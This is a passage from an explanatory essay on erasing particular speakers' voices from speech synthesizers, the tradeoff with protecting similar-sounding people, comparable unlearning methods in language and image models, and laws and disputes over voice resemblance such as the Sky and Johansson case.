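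Results from the ideal filter suggest a different interpretation. This filter replaces every erased speaker's prompt with a retained speaker's, so the output imitates someone who is allowed to use the system. Its Max-FSSIM was still 0.91 with 15 erased speakers and 0.94 with 100, even though no erased identity had leaked. The scores were high because, according to this embedding model, retained speakers tend to have an erased speaker whose voice is close to theirs.

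Suppose that an operator wanted every output to score below 0.86 against every erased voice, using the verification threshold with which Lertpetchpun and colleagues compare their FSSIM scores. Since no score can exceed 1, an average of 0.91 is possible only if a minimum share $p$ of the outputs exceeds the limit:

$$0.91\le 0.86\,(1-p)+1\cdot p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\ge\frac{0.91-0.86}{1-0.86}\approx36\%$$

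With 100 erased speakers, the same calculation gives at least 57%. The true shares are probably higher than these minimums because few outputs would score close to 1. A rule that kept all speech this far from every erased voice would therefore exclude a large share of the retained voices.

The exact shares depend on the limit, and 0.86 may be too strict here. It is a threshold for comparing two recordings, but Max-FSSIM uses each speaker's average embedding. Averaging removes some of the variation between recordings, which tends to raise the scores. A looser limit would spare more people but also allow speech that sounds more like an erased speaker. A better embedding model might separate the voices more clearly and reduce this tradeoff.

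In experiments on 15 speakers from outside the training data, training lowered Max-FSSIM from the unaltered model's 0.91. The teacher-guided method reached 0.88 with no loss of clarity in the erased speakers' output, though retained SIM fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The encoder-guided method with the triplet loss reached 0.81, but the erased speakers' WER rose from 2.66% to 18.17% and their naturalness score fell from 4.32 to 3.29. At least for this method, moving far from all the erased voices meant producing speech that was often hard to understand.

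### Requests that arrive one after another

The results so far come from erasing everyone on the list at once, but real requests arrive over months or years. Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore erased speakers from VoiceBox one at a time. Each erasure started from the model produced by the previous one and did not reuse recordings of speakers already erased. The researchers compared existing methods with their own, CORTIS, which restricts each update to avoid undoing earlier erasures. Before any erasures, SIM was 0.649 for retained speakers and 0.721 for the first speaker to be erased.

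| Method | Retained SIM after 1, 2 and 3 requests | First erased speaker's SIM after 1, 2 and 3 requests |
|---|---|---|
| SGU | 0.479, 0.348, 0.315 | 0.165, 0.178, 0.233 |
| TGU | 0.624, 0.563, 0.582 | 0.164, 0.612, 0.603 |
| CORTIS | 0.602, 0.553, 0.557 | 0.162, 0.185, 0.172 |

SGU kept the erased speakers suppressed but damaged the retained voices further with each request. After the second request, retained speakers averaged well below 0.46, the study's minimum for successful retention. After the third, they averaged 0.315, which is within the range for recordings of different people. In the earlier study, erasing ten people at once with SGU left retained speakers at 0.523. Erasing people in successive requests doesn't explain all of this difference, because SGU did worse after a single request in the later study (0.479) than in the earlier one (0.586).

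By contrast, TGU preserved retained voices fairly well, but each new erasure brought back the previously erased voice. After the third request, for example, the second person's SIM rose from 0.198 to 0.546, and the model suppressed only the third person's voice. Two methods that limit how much the weights can change also kept SIM for retained voices above 0.54, but the first speaker's SIM returned to 0.638 under one and 0.553 under the other.

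An operator could avoid this by running TGU again on everyone who has ever opted out. By the third request, that would take 87.5 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 29 hours for the latest request alone. The operator would also have to keep recordings of the people who had asked it to delete their data.

CORTIS avoided both failures throughout the study. After five requests, all five erased speakers scored between 0.033 and 0.178. Retained SIM was 0.562 after the fourth request and 0.527 after the fifth, a total loss of 0.122 from the original model. Kim and colleagues describe the retained scores as nearly flat, and the scores were steady between the second and fourth requests. Over all five, though, the average loss was 0.024 per request. A large service could receive thousands of requests, and at that rate just three more would take the average retained speaker below 0.46.

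Five requests are too few to establish a trend, and small changes to the method's settings affected the result as much as several additional requests did. One setting controls how many directions of change CORTIS protects after each erasure. With 20, 30 and 40 directions, retained SIM after three requests was 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557. The scores do not rise or fall steadily with the setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the variation. The damage may also have been limited because CORTIS used only 1,000 training steps for each request after the first, compared with 10,000 for SGU and TGU.

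Some retained speakers probably lost much more than the average. Between the first and third requests, the standard deviation of retained SIM under CORTIS rose from 0.089 to 0.113. The study labels these figures as variation across speakers in one place and across repeated runs in another. If they describe speakers, and each person's loss was unrelated to their earlier score, the losses themselves would have a standard deviation of

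$$\sqrt{0.113^2-0.089^2}\approx0.07$$

around an average of 0.045. With a bell curve, about one retained speaker in six would have lost more than 0.115 over just those two requests, while about a quarter would have gained. The study doesn't report whether the people who lost most sounded like any of the three people it had erased.

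## Can similar speakers be protected during removal?

On VoiceBox, plain teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) already spared moderately similar speakers. People whose voices are more similar to the erased one probably need more protection. The table lists measures an operator could take, though nobody has shown that any of them protects a close relative or a near-double.

| Measure | Whom it should protect | Where researchers or companies have tried it |
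|---|---|---|
| Training on retained speakers in general | Typical retained speakers | Speech synthesis, with one test of moderately similar speakers |
| Limiting which weights change | Retained speakers in general | Speech synthesis, with no separate test of similar speakers |
| Limiting the direction of changes | People erased earlier | Speech synthesis |
| Extra training on the nearest neighbors | People who sound like an erased speaker | Language models and image generators |
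| Longer voice prompts | Similar speakers whose voices differ measurably | Recognition of real speech |
| Proof of identity | People whom a filter matches by mistake | Commercial voice cloning, as a check on consent |

### How CORTIS limits each change

CORTIS, the method from the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, adds two restrictions to TGU, mainly so that a new erasure doesn't undo earlier ones. It works as follows:

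1. The software computes the Fisher information of every weight, which is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A high value means that small changes to the weight affect the loss a lot. The software does this for the person to be erased ($F_{new}$), for a sample of retained speakers ($F_R$), and for everyone erased earlier ($F_1, F_2, \dots$).
2. It ranks the weights by

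$$\text{saliency}=\frac{F_{new}+\epsilon}{\max(F_R,\,F_1,\,F_2,\dots)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Training may change only the top 30%.

3. During training, the software saves the gradient at regular intervals, and afterwards it extracts the 40 directions that best summarize these snapshots. It merges them with the directions from earlier requests into a set of fixed size, $U$.
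4. At the next request, it removes from each weight update $\delta$ the part that lies along the stored directions:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

The last step, projection, protects earlier erasures. Retained speakers affect only the ranking, through an average in which similar speakers hardly count. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 100 for the erased speaker and for seven similar people, and 1 for the other 6,993 retained speakers. The average over retained speakers is about 1.1, so the weight's saliency is about 91 and training will probably change it.

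The formula could instead treat each similar speaker separately, as it already does for people erased earlier. The saliency would then be 1, and training would favor weights that matter only for the erased speaker. Nobody has tried this, and the erasure might be weak if few such weights exist.

### What the ablations show

Kim and colleagues varied the parts of CORTIS to see what each contributes. The table shows the average speaker similarity (SIM) for retained speakers, which was 0.649 before erasure.

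| Version | After 1 request | After 2 requests | After 3 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights, with projection | 0.602 | 0.553 | 0.557 |
| 30% of weights, without projection | 0.602 | 0.528 | 0.546 |
| 20% of weights, with projection | 0.625 | 0.601 | 0.523 |

Projection clearly lowered SIM for the people erased earlier. After the third request, the first two speakers' SIMs were 0.172 and 0.148 with projection, compared with 0.334 and 0.397 without it. For retained speakers, projection raised SIM by only 0.025 and 0.011.

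The limit on which weights can change didn't help retained speakers on average. At the first request there are no stored directions, so CORTIS is just TGU with this limit. After the same number of training steps, retained speakers scored 0.602 under CORTIS and 0.624 under plain TGU. Kim and colleagues conclude from the third request that restricting training to 20% of the weights harms retained voices. But this stricter limit did better after the first two requests, so chance may explain the difference.

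They also report that the selected weights differed greatly between erased speakers. For any two speakers, the weights selected for both made up between 5% and 20% of the weights selected for either. Two random selections of 30% of the weights would overlap by about 18% on this measure ($0.09/0.51$), so the difference is less striking than it sounds. At most three selections of this size fit into a network without overlapping, so the software has to reuse some weights from the fourth request on.

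Reuse could matter more when the erased voices are similar. The experiment didn't test this, because its five erased speakers sounded very different from one another. If a man asked to be erased after his brother, the weights and directions that matter most for his voice might be the ones that CORTIS protects for his brother's. Training would then have to use less suitable ones, which could affect more retained speakers. However, erasing the brother's voice might already have suppressed much of the man's.

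CORTIS took 3.5 hours on two graphics processors for the third request, compared with 29 hours for TGU. An operator could therefore use some of the time saved for extra training on similar speakers.

### Training more on the nearest examples

The clearest test of such extra training comes from language models. Xu and colleagues trained models to stop giving facts about particular people, such as the birthplace of the novelist Stephen King. Because the retained examples closest to the forgotten ones lost the most, their method, KARU, draws those examples more often during training. It ranks the retained examples by distance from the forgotten set, and gives each one the sampling weight

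$$w=1+\beta\,\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{K}\Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of examples in the favored group and $\beta$ is the maximum extra weight.

KARU measures distance in the model's internal representations using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the forgotten examples spread in each direction. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this separated forgotten from retained examples better than two simpler distances. The ranking by distance barely changed during training, with a rank correlation of 0.998, so the software needs to compute it only once.

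The table shows how adding neighbor sampling to the rest of KARU affects scores under two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduced. The retained facts in this test are neighbors of the forgotten ones.

| Algorithm | Neighbor sampling | Retained facts (higher is better) | Forgotten facts, all tests (lower is better) | Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts (lower is better) |
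|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO | Yes | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | No | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO | Yes | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

The original model scored 87.6 on the retained facts, so neighbor sampling recovered about a quarter of the drop in their score. The average score for forgotten facts hardly changed, but adversarial prompts designed to elicit those facts became more successful in both cases. Protecting the neighbors may have made the forgotten facts easier to elicit. Xu and colleagues also found that too large a $\beta$ weakens forgetting.

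### Protecting neighbors in image generators

Researchers face a similar problem when they make an image generator forget one breed of dog but not the others. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, present a method called FADE. The software generates pictures of every concept, averages their embeddings, and takes the five concepts nearest to the target as its neighbors. During the erasure, an adjacency loss penalizes any change in the model's predictions for those neighbors:

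$$L_{adj}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^-}(x)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ is the set of neighbors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\theta^-}$ are the predictions of the original and altered models.

Thakral and colleagues erased nine kinds of dog, flower and bird from an image generator, one at a time. Afterwards, a classifier recognized between 90% and 97% of the generated pictures of similar kinds, and at most 0.4% of the pictures of the erased kind. Receler, an earlier method, also erased its targets completely, but the classifier recognized no more than about 6% of the pictures of similar kinds.

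The adjacency loss may not fully explain these results. When Thakral and colleagues left it out for one breed, accuracy on neighbors fell from 92.6% to 80.2%, but the erasure also mostly failed, succeeding on only 25.4% of pictures. On a scale that combines erasure and retention, FADE scored at least 94.6 out of 100 in automatic tests with a classifier but only 59.5 with 40 human judges, though this was still the best result of the six methods they judged.

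Later methods often protect similar concepts better but erase the target less completely. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, subtract the erased concept's directions and then add back part of what it shares with its neighbors. After they removed ten dog breeds, a classifier still recognized 91.9% of pictures of the other breeds, but also 26.8% of pictures of the erased breeds. With RECE, an older method, it recognized 19.5% of pictures of the other breeds and 2.0% of pictures of the erased ones.

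*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) reports a milder tradeoff over 100 successive removals, and is relevant here mostly because the test used celebrities' faces. Two protective modules raised recognition of retained faces from 54.4% to 65.9%, but also raised recognition of erased faces from 0.3% to 3.5%. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a new method preserved other cartoon characters better than its predecessor, but suppressed Mickey Mouse less when erasing him and Snoopy together.

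Another approach needs no examples of neighbors. *GRACE* (2026) takes the embedding of a text prompt, removes the part that lies along the erased concept, as in the earlier geometric example, and uses the rest as the target for what the model should keep. This suits a prompt such as "Snoopy on a beach", where the beach should stay. For voices, it would train the model to reproduce an erased speaker's sister poorly, because the target would lack the features the two share.

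These results probably make the problem look easier than it is for voices, because a synthesizer has only the sound of the voice prompt to distinguish similar speakers. An image generator receives the name of what it should draw, and "beagle" and "bluetick" are different words even if the dogs look alike. Shi and colleagues' method even checks the prompt for erased concepts before selecting which edits to apply.

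### How this could work for voices

No published speech study appears to have given extra weight to an erased speaker's neighbors, so the following is a proposal.

The operator would first rank voices by similarity to the erased one, preferably using the synthesizer's internal representations as well as a separate speaker embedding model. It would then need recordings of the people with the most similar voices and their consent to use them. If one stranger in a thousand sounds similar enough, finding 50 such people means comparing the erased voice with about 50,000 others. A service with many users could search their recordings, but it should ask the users first because the comparison uses biometric data. Relatives of the erased speaker could also volunteer.

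Generated voices might help when there are too few recordings of similar speakers. Thakral and colleagues used generated pictures of neighboring concepts, and VoiceBox can produce random voices when it has no voice prompt. The operator could generate thousands of voices and keep those closest to the removed one. They would be easy to produce, but they might vary less than recordings of real people.

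By the earlier estimate, LibriHeavy's seven or so similar speakers supply only about 0.08% of TGU's training samples. KARU's weighting would help only a little. With $\beta=3$ and a favored group of 700 speakers, it would raise the seven's share to about 0.28%, and training would still use about 70 samples of a single erased speaker for each sample of a similar one. For the seven to make up a tenth of the retained samples, the software would have to draw each of them 111 times as often as other speakers, which would lower the ratio to 2.5 to one.

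Training could also use an adjacency loss, which for VoiceBox would be

$$L_{near}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_t(w,y,x^{n};\theta^-)-v_t(w,y,x^{n};\theta)\big\rVert^2$$

where $x^n$ is a neighbor's recording. This asks the altered model to treat the neighbor exactly as the original did. Its weight can't grow without limit, because a model that trains heavily on a few voices may lose its ability to imitate others.

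Finally, the operator should keep some neighbors out of the training and test the model on them, since in Dolgova and Stich's theory, repairs to retained examples don't necessarily extend to new ones. It should also test the model on unusual recordings of the erased speaker, such as whispering, shouting or a bad phone line, because KARU's results suggest that ordinary prompts could miss a weakness that neighbor training creates.

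### When the model can't tell two people apart

Even a perfect choice of neighbors can't remove the underlying conflict. *SPEED* (2025), a method for image generators, edits the model only in directions that leave retained concepts unchanged. A simple linear model shows what happens to such an edit as two voices converge. Let the erased speaker and a neighbor have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of $r$. An edit that spares the neighbor completely can only use the part of the erased speaker's vector that the neighbor doesn't share, which has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. To change the erased speaker's output by one unit, the edit must have a size of at least

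$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

This is 2.3 for $r=0.9$ and 7.1 for $r=0.99$. A larger edit also changes every other voice that lies partly in the same direction, so protecting one neighbor can harm other people. At $r=1$, no such edit exists.

The limit also applies to nonlinear models. Suppose a three-second prompt could equally well have come from either of two sisters, one of whom has opted out. If the system imitates the voice with probability $q$, it fails the erased sister with probability $q$ and the retained sister with probability $1-q$, so the two failure rates add up to 1 for any $q$.

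Some real people's voices may be almost too similar for software to tell apart. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested how well software could identify 1,168 Japanese voice actors from clips of three to four seconds. The best combination of embedding models still named the wrong actor for about 2.6% of clips. In a harder test, with references from different recordings, the error rate was 13.0% even after further processing to separate the speakers. Voice actors are an extreme case because their trained voices are similar and each actor performs in many styles.

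Kato attributes the remaining errors to the geometry of the embeddings, and adjusting the scores didn't remove them. A different embedding model can still help, because it may distinguish two people whom another model can't tell apart. With a general English model, about half of the clones made from people outside the group matched one of the actors, compared with between 1.5% and 10% with a model trained on Japanese voice actors.

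### Longer voice prompts

A longer prompt gives the system more evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the scores of an erased and a retained speaker from three-second prompts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages one standard deviation apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the system would misjudge each speaker 31% of the time. If a 30-second prompt amounted to ten independent three-second samples, averaging their scores would reduce the variation enough to lower the error rate to about 6%.

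Samples from one recording aren't independent, though, because the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood are the same. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the error rate falls only to about 25%, and making the recording longer can't bring it below 24%. Several short clips from different days would help more than one long clip.

Requiring more audio would also hinder someone who has only a voicemail of the person they want to imitate. It would do little to protect people with hours of podcasts online, and it would exclude some people who have lost their speech and have few old recordings. For an altered model, the benefit also depends on training, because a network that learned its exceptions from short prompts may not use the extra evidence in longer ones.

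### Proof of identity

If a user's prompt matches an erased speaker, the service can also ask for proof of identity instead of refusing. Kato likewise recommends that systems for tracing clones be able to abstain, and that people review uncertain cases. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the roughly 9,000 people whom the filter matched by mistake could continue after proving their identity.

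Voice-cloning companies run related checks, mostly to confirm consent. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish text-to-speech system, describes two levels of checking. For a "professional" clone, the user must read something aloud live, and software compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. An instant clone requires only the user's statement that the speaker has agreed. The service asks for separate consent to the biometric comparison and does not store the speaker embeddings.

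A live reading is least reliable for people who sound like the erased speaker. A man could upload recordings of his brother, whose voice was erased, and read the sentence himself, and the software might accept the match. The operator could prevent this by making the clone from the live reading and ignoring the uploads. People who can no longer speak would need another check, such as an identity document together with evidence that the old recordings are theirs, because the document alone doesn't show whose voice is in the file.

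Proof of identity is easiest to use with a speaker filter, because the operator can switch the filter off for a verified user's own voice. An altered model has no such switch, so the operator would have to keep the original model for verified users or find another way to restore their voices. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject methods that keep the original model, because it can still imitate everyone who has opted out. The operator could instead train a small add-on on the verified user's recordings and load it only for that person's account. Nobody has tested this for voices, and an add-on for someone who sounds like an erased speaker might also restore the erased voice.

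None of these checks works for a model that people can download and run themselves, such as F5-TTS. Users can remove a filter and skip an identity check, so similar speakers have only the protection that training has built into the weights.

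## Whose claim should prevail when two people sound alike?

In May 2024, OpenAI stopped offering a synthetic voice called Sky in ChatGPT after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. Although OpenAI withdrew the voice from a product rather than making a model unlearn it, the conflict was the same as in an erasure, because one person wanted her voice protected and another had a similar voice of her own.

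### The dispute over Sky

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) states that Sky was the voice of "a different professional actress using her own natural speaking voice". The company didn't name her, citing her privacy. By its account, the casting call went out on May 10, 2023, and the actors recorded in June and July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first spoke to Johansson on September 11 about her becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and OpenAI released Sky on September 25. Altman contacted her team again on May 10, 2024, three days before OpenAI presented a new version of the system.

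In a statement that Quartz printed in full, Johansson called the voice "so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. She took Altman's one-word post, "her", as a hint that the similarity was intentional, because she voices an AI system in the film *Her*. She said OpenAI "reluctantly" took Sky down after her lawyers sent two letters. Altman said the company had paused the voice "out of respect" for her and had never meant it to resemble hers.

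The available records support OpenAI's account of who made the recordings. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, draws on documents, casting directors and the actress's agent. Reporters who heard the actress's first voice test found her natural voice identical to Sky. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client.

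The company's intent is less certain. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in the same report, said Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI. Nobody has established whether Altman privately suggested her as a model to the people who chose the voice.

At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses, using several models that score how alike voices are. According to Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), Johansson was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. About a dozen were at least as close, and the models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above Johansson. If resemblance alone were enough to have a voice withdrawn, any of them could also have had the Sky actress's voice withdrawn.

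She said through her agent that the backlash felt personal because "it's just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices, but it didn't say what happened to her pay after the pause.

### Protection against deliberate imitation

*Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerned a car commercial. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". Some of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

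California's publicity statute didn't help Midler, because it covered the use of a person's actual voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court let her sue under common law instead, but limited such claims to cases where someone deliberately imitates the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. The judges expressly declined to hold that every imitation in advertising is unlawful.

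The ruling therefore covers imitation but not natural resemblance. Hedwig remained free to sing in her own manner. Midler had strong evidence of intent because company officials conceded at trial that Hedwig had been told to imitate her (Los Angeles Times, 1992). No comparable instruction has emerged in the Sky case. A company could get the same effect by choosing an actor who already sounds like a star, and the opinion doesn't settle whether that would count as deliberate imitation. *Midler* doesn't help a private person who asks for erasure, because the ruling protects only well-known singers.

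### Protection of any voice that listeners recognize

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 drops the requirement of fame. The Act, reproduced in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation, so it covers imitations.

The statute applies less clearly to natural resemblance. Suppose Dana sounds like Clara and publishes a recording of herself that listeners mistake for Clara. Dana can argue that the recording contains neither Clara's actual voice nor a simulation of it. Clara can answer that the statute's definition of a voice depends on whom listeners recognize. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes that the statute gives no method for deciding when a voice is identifiable, and expects disputes over cover bands and celebrity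 impersonators.

The Act's other conditions give Dana more protection. Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices* explains that a person who publishes a voice is liable only if they know the use was unauthorized. A software provider is liable only if its tool's main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice, a condition that a general speech synthesizer would not normally meet.

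The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, explicitly addresses coincidental resemblance between voices. It would give everyone a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice, defined as computer-generated, "highly realistic" representations that are "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice. This covers imitation by software, but not a human impressionist or Dana's unassisted speech. If Dana clones her own voice, however, the output is computer-generated and could fall under the definition. People who have lost their speech and talk through a synthesizer can't avoid this by switching to their natural voice.

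The version introduced in May 2026 had no exception for accidental resemblance. The Senate Judiciary Committee added one, but it applies only if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person who objects either has no public recognition or has a voice with no commercial value. The exception protects Dana if Clara is an unknown private citizen, but not if Clara is a film star, even if Dana has never heard of her.

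Dana could still argue that the replica is of her own voice and that she authorized it, or that listeners wouldn't readily identify it as Clara's. She would also be liable only if she knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the material was an unauthorized replica. It's unclear whether these defenses would succeed, because the bill isn't law and no court has applied it.

The committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, though Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that three Republican senators raised concerns about free speech. This is the third attempt to pass such a bill, after versions from 2024 and 2025 stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES*. In August, the legal blog Byte Back (2026) wrote that the bill was still far from becoming law. If it does not pass before the current Congress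 ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Even if the federal bill passes, Tennessee's law would probably survive, as Byte Back notes, because the bill preserves claims under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. Dana might then be safe under the federal exception but still face a claim in Tennessee.

### Protection of a person's own data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bases claims on whether data is about a person, not on whether listeners recognize that person. Article 17 lets a person demand the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her" on certain grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent a company relied on and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

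Clara's recordings are her personal data, and so is a speaker embedding that a company computes from them and stores under her name. Synthetic speech presented as hers probably is too, since it relates to an identifiable person. But a recording of Dana is Dana's data, no matter how much she sounds like Clara. The regulation gives Clara no right to have it erased, and Dana has the same rights over it as Clara has over her own recordings.

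This boundary favors similar speakers but doesn't fit zero-shot synthesis well, because a model can still imitate Clara after the company deletes her recordings. A filter that blocks the imitation has to keep her embedding. The regulation restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, so the company may need explicit consent from Clara and from the users whose voices it checks.

None of these laws specifies how similar a voice must be to an erased voice before it is blocked too. The U.S. Senate bill shields general-purpose synthesizers from liability for replicas their users publish, and imposes no general duty to monitor. The companies that already block certain voices have chosen their own similarity thresholds.

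### The case for a wide margin

Forgers can get around a system that blocks only close matches, for example by slightly altering a recording or getting help from a relative of the person whose voice was erased. The imitation doesn't have to be perfect, because a parent who gets a call from what sounds like their daughter in trouble is unlikely to compare the voice with a recording.

The harm from a fake is also hard to undo. Money sent to a fraudster may be gone within minutes, and a fabricated recording can keep circulating after its creator deletes it. Someone wrongly refused by a filter knows at once and can often wait for a review, while someone whose voice has been faked may not find out until after the damage is done.

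People who aren't famous can be victims too. In remarks quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the act, argued that "students and everyday Americans", as well as artists, need protection from scammers. Private people have less chance than celebrities of getting a fake corrected in the news.

### The case for a narrow margin

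If everyone has a right to decide about copies of their own voice, Dana has it too. A wide margin lets Clara's decision override Dana's, even though Dana hasn't imitated anyone and may not know Clara exists. Kim and colleagues raised this conflict when they proposed voice unlearning.

An actor who sounds like a listed celebrity could lose income from synthetic voice work without having copied anyone, and the Arizona State comparison suggests that quite a few people sound similar to professional voices. Someone who can no longer speak could lose the use of their own voice in daily life. These harms may affect some groups more than others, since a recognizer may confuse speakers of some accents more often.

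Determined forgers can also switch to a model that they run themselves, while honest users of a commercial service still face its refusals.

### Weighing one error against the other

Much of the disagreement is about how often each error happens and how bad it is. Let $p$ be the share of matching requests that are really attempts to imitate an erased person, $H$ the harm done by one successful fake, and $C$ the cost of refusing one honest user. Refusing every match does less harm than allowing every match if

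$$pH>(1-p)\,C\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{H}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the earlier example, a filter wrongly matched 9,000 of a million users. Suppose it also stopped 90 real attempts at imitation. It would then refuse 100 honest people for every forger, which would be justified only if one fake did more than 100 times as much harm as one refusal. That is plausible if the fake is used to empty a bank account and the refusal stops someone from narrating a holiday video, but much less plausible if the refusal leaves a patient unable to speak.

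If honest users can quickly prove who they are, $C$ falls to the inconvenience of a short delay for most of them, and a wide margin becomes much easier to defend. So the margin can be wide if a match only triggers a request for proof of identity, but it should be narrow if a match means a final refusal.

### What a fair procedure could include

Clara, who is asking for the erasure, should first have to show that the voice is hers. Otherwise, a rival could get a competing actor's voice removed. The takedown procedure in the U.S. Senate bill, which applies to material already published online, doesn't require complainants to prove their identity. They sign a notice that identifies the person and the material and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The bill relies instead on a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, and a false notice counts as knowing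 if the sender didn't consider the matter in good faith.

When a filter refuses Dana's voice prompt, the operator should tell her that the voice resembled a protected one and how she can appeal. It shouldn't name Clara, whose decision to opt out is private. Withholding the name makes the refusal harder for Dana to contest, so a human reviewer with access to both voices should examine the case. European law may already require something similar for serious cases. Article 22 of the data-protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and when it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human review. Losing one's only voice might count as a significant effect, though being refused a holiday narration would hardly qualify.

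If Dana proves that the voice is her own, she should get access to it through her account, and the exception should last so that she doesn't have to appeal again whenever the list grows. The operator can record which account produced which audio, so that investigators could trace a fake of Clara if it came from Dana's account.

People whose published material a platform has removed would have a much harder time under the bill. To get it restored, they would need a signature witnessed in person by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring it. Restoration would be optional, because the bill's text applies only if the platform "opts to" restore the material, although Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* describes it as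 automatic if nobody sues. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to comply could face damages of up to $750,000 per work, so a cautious one may choose to leave the material down.

Two weeks without a voice would seriously harm someone who speaks through a synthesizer. Such users should keep access during the review, perhaps only for live conversation and not for downloadable files, which are easier to misuse.

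Proof of identity shows whose voice it is, but not whether its owner is using it honestly. Dana could clone her own voice and sell advertisements in which listeners think they hear Clara. That dispute would be about a particular use of the voice, which is closer to *Midler*. A complaint about the advertisements would deal with it and still let Dana use her voice in other work.

An altered model has no filter that the operator can switch off for Dana. If unlearning has damaged her voice, she may never learn the cause, and winning an appeal wouldn't by itself restore it. The operator would have to look for people like her before releasing the altered model and tell users that an erasure may affect similar voices. If it had no way to restore those voices, it would have to delay the release.
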